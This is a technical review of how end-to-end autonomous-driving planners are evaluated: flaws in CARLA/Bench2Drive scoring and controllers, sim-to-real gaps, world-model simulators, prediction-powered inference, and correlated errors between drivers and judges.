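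A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 × 0.50 = 50, the same as a car that drives half the route perfectly and then gets stuck (50 × 1 = 50). A car that completes its route without hitting anyone but runs two red lights scores slightly lower, at 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 49.

The score also depends on what the car does after a collision. If it hits a pedestrian a tenth of the way along the route and stays there, it scores 10 × 0.50 = 5. If it drives on and finishes the route, it scores 100 × 0.50 = 50, even though most legal systems treat leaving the scene as an aggravating factor.

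The penalties come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition, and CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* presents them as "ordered by severity". That order is reasonable, but the size of each factor is a decision about how much harm a unit of progress is worth, and the organisers have since changed it. According to CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty for a route is now

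P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for that type.

The two formulas can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose a route has ten equal sections and a model hits another vehicle in every one. Under the multiplied penalties, it scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 if it stops after one section, 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 after two, and only 0.6 if it finishes, so it scores highest by stopping after two. Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 1 for illustration, it scores 5 after one section, 6.7 after two and 9.1 at the end, so driving on always raises the score. But ten collisions now lower the score much less than before, and neither formula measures danger.

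The success rate allows no such trade-off, because one infraction of any kind fails the route. Killing a pedestrian therefore counts the same as missing a stop sign, but the success rate exposes failures that averaging hides in the Driving Score. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight planners through all 220 routes themselves. Results for seven of the planners are below.

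| Planner | Type | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules, with exact object positions | 96.6 | 91.2% |
| TFv6 | End-to-end network, cameras and lidar | 94.5 | 85.9% |
| SimLingo | Language model | 87.7 | 71.2% |
| SparseDriveV2 | End-to-end network that rates ready-made paths | 87.2 | 70.0% |
| Orion | Language model with a separate path generator | 75.3 | 51.1% |
| VAD | End-to-end network | 46.2 | 17.9% |
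| UniAD | End-to-end network | 37.6 | 11.0% |

A Driving Score of 94.5 sounds nearly perfect, yet TFv6 failed 31 of the 220 routes. SimLingo and SparseDriveV2 each failed more than 60.

### The controller's share of the score

The UniAD and VAD results in that table come from runs with a corrected version of the benchmark software, because Aghajanzadeh and colleagues had found that the standard version was doing some of the steering. Both models output a path, which Bench2Drive's default controller turns into steering. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about four metres ahead on the model's path, and another towards the next point on the official route. It uses the route angle instead of the model's if the route angle is smaller or the car is far off its intended course.

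The designers meant this to smooth out noise on straight roads. In some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames. The controller keeps pulling the car back to the route, so a model that drifts, like the first one in the lane example, never has to deal with its own drift. The substitution can also cancel a sharp swerve around an obstacle.

On a ten-route subset, switching the override off cut UniAD's Driving Score from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. The team also tested a program that ignores all sensor data, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route points. It scored 48.6. A gap of four or five points means little on only ten routes, so the standard score barely separated two of the best-known planners from this program.

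The route points also differed from those in UniAD's training data. In training, the next point was typically 5 metres ahead, but in the benchmark it was typically 65 metres ahead and moved in jumps. With spacing closer to the training data, UniAD recovered to 26.1 and VAD rose to 59.3. Of the eight planners in the study, only these two pass their paths to the default controller, so the override does not explain the high scores in the table.

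Controller settings affect results even without such a fault. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports three runs of one trained model on the 220 routes, with only the rule for choosing a safe speed changed between runs. The Driving Score ranged from 69.5, at the fastest setting, to 74.3, and the success rate ranged from 40% to 49%.

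Scores also vary by chance. Wang and colleagues put the difference between runs of the same model at about five points, and most published scores come from a single run. In the published scores they collected, SparseDriveV2 beats SimLingo by 89.2 to 86.0, but when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran the models, SimLingo was ahead by half a point. Both gaps are smaller than the difference between runs, so neither shows which model drives better.

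### Do scores on recorded driving predict scores in the simulator?

Simulated driving takes hours per model, so developers would like to know whether a quick test on recorded data gives the same ranking. Wang and colleagues reviewed published results for 15 planners and found eight with a full set of scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They calculated rank correlations with the Driving Score. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

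| Measure on recorded driving | Planners | Rank correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS (the whole NAVSIM score) | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |
| Displacement error | 7 (a separate set) | −0.36 |

Low displacement error is good, so a useful error measure would have a correlation with Driving Score close to −1. The correlation of −0.36 is in the right direction, but with only seven planners, a correlation that strong would often occur by chance. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-lowest Driving Score.

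In the table, scores for avoiding collisions on recorded data predict the Driving Score less well than scores for making progress do. Much of this is due to one planner, SafeDrive. It has the best collision, road-boundary and time-to-collision scores of the eight planners and ranks third on PDMS, but it ranks only fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive avoids other vehicles so cautiously that it collects penalties for slow driving and runs out of time.

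That explanation fits their own data poorly. The Driving Scores they use for this comparison follow Bench2Drive's rules, which leave slow driving out of the score and report it separately. Counting it lowers the score of another planner, Hydra-NeXt, from 73.9 to 65.9. SafeDrive also has the third-highest NAVSIM progress score of the eight. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt both make less progress there but score nine and seven points higher than SafeDrive in the simulator. SafeDrive may hesitate only when other vehicles react to it, or differences in networks, sensors and training data may explain the gap. The published averages aren't enough to tell which.

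With only eight planners, these correlations are very uncertain. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to about 0.67. With all eight planners, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions and from 0.3 to 0.97 for progress. The data therefore do not establish that progress is the better predictor. The planners' collision scores are also tightly bunched, which makes the planners hard to rank on collisions.

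The Driving Score also starts from the share of the route completed, a problem that a larger sample would not remove. A planner that keeps moving scores well on both NAVSIM's progress term and route completion, so some of the 0.83 comes from this overlap. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues similarly found that, across their eight planners, speed relative to traffic had a correlation of 0.85 with the Driving Score, although speed is not a term in it. Slow planners tended to get stuck and leave routes unfinished. Wang and colleagues have evidence that one benchmark predicts another, but their comparison included no driving on real roads. The Driving Score would be a strange measure of road safety anyway, since hitting a pedestrian only halves it.

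Wang and colleagues also suggest how small faults on recorded data could become large ones in simulation. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little of its NAVSIM score, but over a longer drive it may miss a green light, wait through the red and fall further behind. They call this the snowball effect and offer it only as a possible explanation. Routes of 150 metres leave little time for delays to build up this way, but a car can drift out of its lane in a few seconds.

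### Waymo's scaling result

Waymo's researchers approached the same question differently. Instead of comparing planners from different laboratories, they trained a series of models with one design and increasing amounts of computation, then adapted them to drive a set route in simulation. Some of the other vehicles repeated recorded movements, and others were learned agents that could interact with the ego vehicle. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that error on recorded data and failures in simulation both fell along similar curves. For failures the curve is

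failures = a × Cᵇ + K

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and K is a number of failures that more computation does not remove.

For example, suppose b is −0.3, K is 100, and a model has 1,000 failures. Using ten times the computation halves the 900 removable failures, leaving 550 in total. Another tenfold increase leaves 325. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and removes half as many failures.

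The researchers conclude that performance on recorded data can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. This holds for their series of models, which differ mainly in scale, but other changes that lower the error on recorded data may not improve the driving. The blind network on nuScenes, for example, had a low error, yet getting better at extending the car's current motion would never have taught it to stop for a pedestrian.

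*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), however, found that more accurate predictions of other road users' movements did not always lead to better driving. The study connected several prediction networks to several planners, and in some cases a network with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the full-sized one or better. Driving also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next. If the predictions for a cyclist alternate between turning and going straight, the planner may brake and accelerate for no reason, even if the predictions are accurate on average.

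More data of the same kind may also stop helping. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that learned by imitation had fewer simulated collisions as the training set grew, but the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

### Questions during the drive

A simulator can also test how well a vision-language model answers questions while it drives. Most question-and-answer tests use recorded images, so they seldom include a car that has drifted onto the verge or is facing the wrong way. *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriveCommenter, a program that reads the exact state of the simulator and writes correct answers for any situation, including these. The model under test answers the same questions from camera images or a map-like view from above. Its last answer must give a direction, such as "change lane left", and one of four speed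 commands: keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop. A controller then carries out these instructions.

The team tested three small, general-purpose models with two to four billion parameters. The best combination of model and settings had a Driving Score of 58.9. Every success rate was 0% or 20%, which suggests the test used only a few routes. No model scored above 8.3 out of 100 on questions about which vehicles might collide with the ego vehicle and why.

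A model that rarely identifies a collision risk can still get more than half marks for driving, perhaps partly because of the software's fallback. If the model's reply contains no usable command, the software keeps the car on its route at its current speed. The sightless program that scored 48.6 did much the same on a different set of routes, so a score in the forties or fifties is weak evidence that a model understood anything.

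Step-by-step reasoning had mixed results in Jia and colleagues' tests, although they report that it made the driving worse and blame the long chains of text that the models had to handle. The average Driving Score fell from 39.9 to 29.6, but three of the six pairs of runs improved. Large losses among the others pulled the average down, above all for Google's Gemma 3, which dropped from 49.5 to 9.5 when it used the view from above. Gemma also began to output made-up speed limits. With camera images, its score for the speed limit fell from full marks to 19 when the chain of questions was added.

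*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models made for driving on all 220 routes and found success rates between 3% and 13%. These models write their decisions in words, so a general-purpose model had to translate the words into steering, throttle and brake. The choice of translator made a large difference, and one driving model, Dolphins, succeeded on 10.0% of routes with one translator and 2.7% with another. SimLingo and Orion, which also contain language models but were trained to produce a path, succeeded on 71% and 51%. The low figures are better evidence about steering by text with small models than about vision-language-action models such as Alpamayo.

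### Traffic that follows a script

In all these CARLA tests, the other vehicles behave according to rules. A scripted car cuts in at a set moment and in a set way. Since developers usually train on drives from the same simulator, a model can learn to predict the script without learning how people behave.

A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*, had a person with a steering wheel drive in the simulator alongside four driving models, including SimLingo. The person drove ahead of the model, blocked its way or cut in front of it. Cutting in was the hardest case, and most of the models crashed. Several kept pressing the throttle after the impact. The thesis does not link this to the Driving Score, but a score that favours driving on after a collision gives developers no reason to train models to stop.

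A human opponent never repeats a manoeuvre exactly, though, which makes it hard to compare two models fairly. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes traffic recorded by roadside sensors at real intersections and replays it in CARLA copies of those intersections, so the movements are both real and repeatable. But the recorded drivers were responding to the road users around them at the time, not to the model under test.

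### AlpaSim, and scoring programs that are wrong

NVIDIA released the AlpaSim simulator with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, reconstructed by software from camera and lidar recordings of real drives. Separate programs handle the driving model, the images, the traffic, the controller and the physics, so a laboratory can replace one, such as the traffic model, and keep the rest. Other road users can repeat their recorded movements, or a learned traffic model can make them respond to the ego vehicle.

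In June 2026 NVIDIA and two academic partners opened a public competition on AlpaSim. Its score measures how long a model drives without an at-fault incident, such as a collision or leaving the road, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. This is easier to interpret than a Driving Score because it doesn't depend on how collisions are weighed against progress. But estimating an incident rate takes a lot of driving, and the 900 original scenes add up to only five hours. If a model drove through all of them without an incident, its true rate could still be as high as one every 100 minutes, at 95% confidence, which would be very poor for a human driver.

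The competition has two tracks. One uses scenes from nine countries and the other uses private data in nuPlan format. NVIDIA set 15 and 23 November as target dates for choosing the winners, so the October leaderboards were provisional. Teams could also submit their own controller settings, so the rankings didn't reflect the models alone. NVIDIA says it calculates a "DrivingScore" for its own model, Alpamayo 1, in AlpaSim, but its announcement gives no figure.

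NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) includes a list of corrections, which records that the scoring program had wrongly failed cars for leaving their permitted corridor. The organisers fixed the fault on 22 October, rescored every entry and kept the old standings on view. Earlier, the off-road check had not been switched on for the nuPlan track, so a car could cut a corner across the pavement without penalty. In some other scenes, a car that exactly followed the recorded human path would still have broken a rule.

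Bench2Drive had similar faults for longer. Its comfort score uses limits on acceleration, jerk and turning that nuPlan's developers set for data with 10 readings a second and angles in radians. CARLA records 20 readings a second and measures angles in degrees. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's scoring program converted neither. This doubled the jerk values and multiplied the turning values by about 57, so almost any movement counted as uncomfortable. The program also scored each second separately, so a car passed the comfort test for every second it was parked.

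As a result, the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97. VAD and UniAD ranked as the two most comfortable planners because they spent nearly half their time stationary. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, VAD fell from first to fifth of the eight and SimLingo from third to last. In the corrected figures, higher-scoring planners did not drive more harshly than others that drove at similar speeds, although the old figures had suggested that planners must drive harshly to score well.

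Running recorded human drives and a parked car through the scoring program before any model would have caught several of these faults. If careful human drivers fail, or the parked car gets top marks, the program needs fixing first.

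## How well simulated driving predicts driving on real roads

Even with a correct scoring program, a simulated test only measures driving in a simulator. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the matching real situation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways this gap can make a test result misleading. A car may pass in simulation when it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence, or it may fail in simulation when it would pass on the road, a false alarm that leads engineers to look for a fault in the car when the fault is in the simulator.

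A simulator can match the real failure rate and still miss real failures and raise false alarms. Suppose a car drives the same 1,000 scenes in simulation and in reality, and fails 10 each time. If only five of those failures happen in the same scenes, the simulator missed half of the real failures and raised five false alarms, even though its results match reality in 990 of the 1,000 scenes.

### Four kinds of realism

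"Realistic" can refer to at least four properties of a simulator, and a simulator can have some of them without the others.

| What matches reality | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Images look right | Ask people, or compute how similar the simulated and real images are |
| The driving model responds to the sensor data as it would to real data | Give it real and simulated data for the same moment and compare its plans |
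| Other road users behave as people do | Compare their speeds, gaps and reactions with those of real traffic |
| Drives have the same outcome | Compare crashes and other failures scene by scene |

Suppose a simulated pedestrian looks like a photograph to any viewer but has slightly softer edges than a real one. The driving model recognises the real pedestrian from 40 metres away and the simulated one from 30. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². At 13 m/s (47 km/h) it needs 27.6 metres to stop, so it stops in time in both cases. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) it needs 35.6 metres, so it stops in time for the real pedestrian but hits the simulated one. The model recognises the simulated pedestrian too late at both speeds, but this changes the outcome only at the higher speed.

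*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reconstructed images change a model's plans. TransFuser, an end-to-end network, made plans from real NAVSIM images and from reconstructed images of the same moments. The two sets were 0.61 metres apart on average, and 1.60 metres at the end of the four-second plan.

Comparing a model's plans on real and reconstructed images with each other, as Wu and colleagues did, is a stricter test of the reconstruction than comparing the plans' displacement errors. A plan one metre to the left of the human driver's path has the same displacement error as a plan one metre to the right, although the two plans are two metres apart. An earlier study, *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), seems to disagree with Wu and colleagues, but it relies on displacement error. It reports that three driving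 models had nearly the same error on real nuScenes images as on reconstructed ones, and takes this as confirmation that the reconstruction is faithful.

The replayed traffic in *DriveE2E* follows real paths but behaves unrealistically because it ignores the ego vehicle. *DriveE2E* uses replay because learned models of reactive traffic can become unstable at busy intersections. However, *AETHER* (2026), a testbed with reactive vehicles, pedestrians and riders, found that collisions in replayed traffic are systematically blamed on the planner under test.

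Simulated and real outcomes can also match when their causes differ. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives the example of a system that brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and brakes hard on real motorways because it falsely detects scraps of tyre. The number of hard stops could be the same in both, but an engineer who used the simulator to find the cause would fix the pedestrian detections and leave the fault that causes the hard braking on motorways.

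### Waabi's realism score

Urtasun, who heads the self-driving truck company Waabi, proposes paired testing to avoid this problem. A truck first makes a real drive. Engineers then build a digital twin of it, a simulated copy with the same road users, weather, light and road surface. The same release of the driving software drives through the twin in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds, and the simulated road users react to it. This produces two paths for one situation, and the score measures how close they are:

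Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World, which means an average relative distance of 0.3%. The formula does not specify what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, an error of 0.3% after 500 metres is 1.5 metres. An error of that size along the road would rarely matter, but a sideways one would take a 2.6-metre-wide truck well out of a 3.7-metre lane, where it has only 0.55 metres to spare on each side. The same 1.5-metre error in a 50-metre manoeuvre would lower the score to 97%, so a high score would be easier to reach on long motorway drives.

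Urtasun describes the sample as "extensive paired tests" but doesn't give the number of drives or say how Waabi chose them. The five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and none involves an emergency. In them, the truck changes lanes for a vehicle on the shoulder, takes an exit, lets others merge, passes a slow truck and makes room for merging traffic.

A high average can also include a complete failure. If 999 drives score 99.8% and one scores zero, the average is still 99.7%. A simulator that goes badly wrong once in 1,000 drives is excellent for most engineering purposes, but crashes are much rarer than that, so the one bad drive could matter more than all the others when estimating the crash rate.

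### From ordinary drives to unobserved crashes

Urtasun calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that Waabi World faithfully replicates real driving, and argues that the best simulators can supply evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. To get from the score to the claim that simulated tests can prove a truck safe, the argument needs several premises:

1. In the drives that Waabi tested, the simulated truck stayed close to the path of the real one.
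2. Those drives fairly represent the driving that the truck will do.
3. A simulator that matches ordinary drives also matches dangerous ones, including crashes that nobody has observed.
4. The simulated tests contain each kind of danger as often as real roads do, or correct for the difference.
5. Therefore, the truck's crash rate in simulation is close to its crash rate on the road.

The published score supports the premise about the tested drives, at least on average. Waabi has not published how it selected those drives, so it is unclear whether they are representative.

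Predicting crashes that have not been observed is the weakest step, because a paired test needs a real drive to compare with the simulated one. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car can brake at up to 7 m/s², but the real limit on a wet road is 5 m/s². In ordinary driving the car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², so the simulated and real paths match, however many pairs the developer collects. If an obstacle then appears 30 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the simulated car stops in 28.6 metres, ignoring reaction time. The real car needs 40 metres and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

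The same can happen with the other parts of the simulator. Drivers who are about to crash may swerve or freeze in ways that ordinary traffic data don't contain, and smoke or flying debris may appear in the camera images. A simulator can therefore score perfectly on ordinary drives and still make large errors in the scenes that matter most for judging whether a system is safe.

Developers often choose simulated scenes to expose failures, so separate evidence is needed on how often those scenes occur on real roads. If a truck crashes in 2 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins, its crash rate per mile depends on how often other drivers cut in that way. The truck would have one such crash every 5 million miles if those cut-ins happened every 10,000 miles, but one every 500,000 miles if they happened every 1,000.

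Urtasun qualifies the headline claim, saying that realism must hold "across a comprehensive range of situations" and that simulation would then reduce road testing, not replace it. Developers can also limit how far they must extrapolate to unobserved crashes by checking parts of the simulator at their limits, for example against measurements of emergency braking on a wet track. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that United Nations guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenes compared.

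It is easier to use simulation to find faults than to show that a truck is safe. If a simulated truck crashes, engineers can investigate the cause and try to reproduce it on a track, so a false alarm only wastes their time. A wrong pass can go unnoticed, because nothing prompts anyone to check whether the real truck would pass too.

### Generated worlds

A simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, as AlpaSim does, has little data for areas the cameras didn't record. Waymo says these reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. A world model avoids this limit by generating the scene. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of video that takes the recent past and the ego vehicle's actions as input and produces the next moment of sensor data.

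Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the self-driving car's route, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a truck facing the wrong way. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

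Wayve, a British developer of driving software, uses its GAIA-3 model in a similar way. The model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the model can generate dangerous "what-if" versions of a scene, vary the visual conditions and show scenes as the sensors of different vehicles would record them. A company whose software runs in several car models could therefore test them all on the same scenes, which recordings from one car don't allow.

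There is little published evidence that these generated worlds predict real driving. Waymo's announcement shows many scenes but no measured comparison with real drives. Wayve says early studies found that simulated results closely matched real ones, and that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth. A lower rejection rate means more scenes pass the checks, but it does not show that a car would drive the same way in the real versions.

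The most specific published result comes from the carmaker Xiaomi, whose team tested six versions of a driving model in a generated world and in real vehicles (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). The two tests ranked the versions in the same order for dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for late braking (−0.84). The correlations are presumably negative because a high score is good in one test and bad in the other.

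This agreement is real evidence, because six versions would fall into the same order by chance only once in 720 times. But with six points, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.2 to 0.99 for lane changes and 0.1 to 0.98 for late braking. Xiaomi doesn't report how many drives each point is based on, and it presents the two behaviours as examples. If each version was better than the last, almost any reasonable test would have produced the same order. A correct ranking also doesn't show how large the risk is. A simulator that reproduced only a tenth of the real failures for every version would still rank them perfectly.

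Developers also train driving models in generated worlds. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes one such system and mentions that the company's road testers noticed better driving afterwards, but it reports no road-test figures.

No one can run a paired test for an elephant on a motorway. But developers could withhold a type of event that their fleet has recorded, such as a fallen tree, from the world model's training. They could then generate similar events and compare the car's simulated responses with its real ones. If the responses matched, the elephant scenes would be more credible, though still not directly validated. Another risk is that a simulator and a driving system built on the same base model share blind spots, which the next section discusses.

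### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies on the reality gap, selected from 4,195 publications. About 76% try to reduce the gap, and 24% only measure it. Most include some evaluation, and 132 directly compare simulated and real results.

However, only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, while 107 compare sensor data or perception performance. The survey groups the most important measures into four families: sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use measures from at least two families, and three use measures from all four.

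This matters because a difference in the sensor data affects a test only if it changes the driving enough to change the verdict. In the pedestrian example, the ten-metre difference in recognition distance affected the verdict at 54 km/h but not at 47. Measuring image similarity alone cannot distinguish these cases. Even the studies that used several families of measures may not have traced the same difference from the sensor data through the driving to the verdict, and the survey could not determine how many did.

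Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend shared sets of paired simulated and real drives, with results reported for every combination of pass and fail. This would distinguish false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in the real drive, from false alarms, where the reverse happens, whereas a single agreement figure combines the two.

The evidence is especially sparse for the systems this report covers. Only eight of the studies tested complete end-to-end driving systems, and three tested systems that reason with a language or foundation model. The survey excludes unpublished industrial work, so companies may know more than has been published. But other researchers can't check unpublished work, and 80% of the published studies release no code, data or other material.

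### Simulating without images

An end-to-end driving network encodes its camera images into an internal representation, a large set of numbers, and plans from that. FlowSim, a simulator developed at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, predicts this representation directly instead of generating images. Its inputs are an earlier representation, the map, the ego vehicle's motion and a list of the other road users with their positions, sizes and speeds. The later part of the driving network, which is unchanged, then uses the predicted representation to produce a trajectory.

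The researchers trained FlowSim to predict the representations that the driving network's encoder produces from real images. They then compared the plans the network made from these predictions with the plans it made from real images. For TransFuser, the plans were an average of 0.38 metres apart at half a second ahead, compared with 0.61 metres for the reconstructed images. Each step took 0.06 seconds instead of 0.45.

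The results with UniAD on nuScenes were more mixed. Half a second ahead, UniAD's plans with FlowSim were 0.53 metres from its plans with real images, compared with 0.31 for a reconstruction method and 0.30 for a model that generates video. At that point, the two image methods still had real images of the preceding moments to work with. Four seconds ahead, when they no longer did, the distance was 0.99 metres for generated video, 0.66 for FlowSim and 0.61 for reconstruction. FlowSim's clearest advantage over reconstruction here was speed, as it took 0.04 seconds compared with 0.13. The video model took 12 minutes.

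FlowSim gains its speed by leaving perception out of the test. Suppose a camera network tends to miss pedestrians in dark clothing at night. FlowSim's list gives a pedestrian's position and size but not the colour of their clothes, so the predicted representation may include a pedestrian whom the real encoder would have missed. FlowSim is therefore better suited to testing a network's planning than its perception.

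Developers must also train a new FlowSim for each driving system, because each encoder has its own representation. The measured comparisons all used recorded positions of the ego vehicle and other traffic. For scenes that depart from the recording, Wu and colleagues show a 5.5-second demonstration in which a car that stopped at a red light in the recording keeps going instead. The demonstration looks plausible, but there is no real drive to compare it with.

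### Correcting simulations with a few real drives

An imperfect simulator can still be useful if engineers know how wrong it is. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. For driving, the predictions are simulated drives, and the measurements are real drives that engineers have also simulated:

estimate = average over the additional simulated drives + average of (real − simulated) over the paired drives

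The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. Suppose engineers want to know how often a car passes within a metre of a cyclist. It does so in 4% of 10,000 simulated drives. The engineers also have 200 paired drives, in which close passes occurred in 14 of the real versions (7%) and 10 of the simulated ones (5%). The rectifier is 7% − 5% = 2 percentage points, so the estimate for real roads is 4% + 2% = 6%.

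The real drives alone would have given an estimate of 7%. The method adjusts this estimate because the simulator produced more close passes in the paired drives than in the large sample, which suggests that the paired drives happened to be slightly harder than usual.

The estimate is also more precise. Suppose nine of the close passes occurred in both versions of the same drive. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 real drives alone. Without simulation, the engineers would need about 430 real drives to reach the same precision.

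How much a simulator helps depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method that also weights the simulated results according to how well they predict the real ones. With n pairs and k additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real results

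With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.9 makes each real drive worth about five. A correlation of 0.5 makes it worth only 1.3.

The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives through intersections, measuring the closest distance to another vehicle. Simulated and real values of this distance had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 pairs of simulated and real drives and 781 additional simulations, the researchers got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. They also tested a four-legged robot, for which the correlation was only 0.07 and the direct method barely improved precision.

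In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to robot arms and needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. They also describe a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

The method doesn't solve the problem of unobserved crashes. Suppose a simulator shows one crash in 100,000 drives, and none of 200 paired drives contains a crash in either version. The rectifier is then zero, so the estimate remains one in 100,000. But 200 real drives without a crash are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which is 1,500 times the estimate. Luo and colleagues state that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, safety-critical failures. The method also assumes that the real and simulated drives are random samples from the same kind of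 driving, but developers tend to collect interesting drives.

### Real vehicles and virtual traffic

Testing on a closed track uses real brakes, tyres and sensors without putting the public at risk. Waabi, which sells an alternative, says that staging a scene takes a lot of staff and preparation, and that the staff can't repeat it exactly. It also says that a track has few vehicles and props compared with a real road, and that testers can't ask a person to step in front of a moving truck, while the dummies used instead don't look or move quite like people.

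In mixed-reality testing, a real truck drives on a track while a computer on board adds virtual road users to its camera and lidar data. Waabi says this takes a few milliseconds. If a virtual child runs out, the physical truck brakes. The virtual road users can react to the truck, and the next test can begin as soon as the last one ends. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 21 studies that used mixed reality to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving, and 28 that put a real vehicle on the road in a partly or wholly simulated environment.

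A mixed-reality test would expose the braking error in the earlier example. On a wet track, the real car would take 40 metres to stop and drive through the virtual obstacle at 36 km/h. The test also includes the onboard computer's real delays and the vehicle's real movement. But the child's appearance and behaviour still come from a simulator, so the truck may respond differently to a real child. Waabi says it has used the method for more than two years, but its description includes no measured comparison with real encounters.

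No place of testing is best for every purpose, and the costs differ as much as the evidence does.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation rebuilt from real drives | Whether software fails in scenes close to recorded ones; average performance, if engineers also have paired real drives | Behaviour far from the recording; rates of rare crashes | Recorded drives and computing time |
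| Generated worlds | Possible failures in rare or unrecorded scenes, for engineers to check elsewhere | Whether the real car would fail too, and how often such scenes occur | Training the world model, and computing time |
| Closed track | How the real vehicle brakes, steers and responds to staged objects | Varied traffic and dangerous encounters with people | Staff, props and preparation for each scene |
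| Mixed reality on a track | How the real vehicle moves when virtual traffic creates danger | Whether real road users would look and behave the same way | A track, a vehicle and a fast onboard simulator |
| Public road | Actual crash rates for the software and roads tested | Rare crashes, until the fleet has driven enough; exact repeats of any event | Vehicles, staff, years of driving and risk to the public |

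## Drivers, simulators and judges that share a model or a score

A test is independent of a driving system if the test's errors are not correlated with the system's. Every test makes some errors, but they do the most harm in scenes where the system also makes errors.

Suppose a driving model misreads 100 of 10,000 scenes, and an automated judge also misreads 100. A fault goes unnoticed when both misread the same scene. If the errors are independent, the judge misreads 1% of the scenes that the driver misreads, so one fault gets through. More generally, let d be the driver's error rate, j the judge's, and ρ the correlation between their errors:

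P(both err) = d × j + ρ × √(d(1 − d) × j(1 − j))

With d and j at 0.01 and ρ at 0.3, the result is 0.0031, so about 31 faults get through per 10,000 scenes instead of one. The judge is right in 99% of scenes either way, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The developer has to measure how often the judge errs in the scenes where the driver errs.

A test of a driving model can lose its independence if developers train the model on the score later used to test it, or build the model from the same network as its judge or simulator.

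### Training on the test score

Imitation trains a planner to match the human driver's path. *SilentWAM* (2026) notes that this "does not directly optimize the evaluation metrics". Many developers therefore add a second training stage that does. Some train the planner to predict the PDMS of each path in a fixed library, and the planner then picks the path with the best predicted score.

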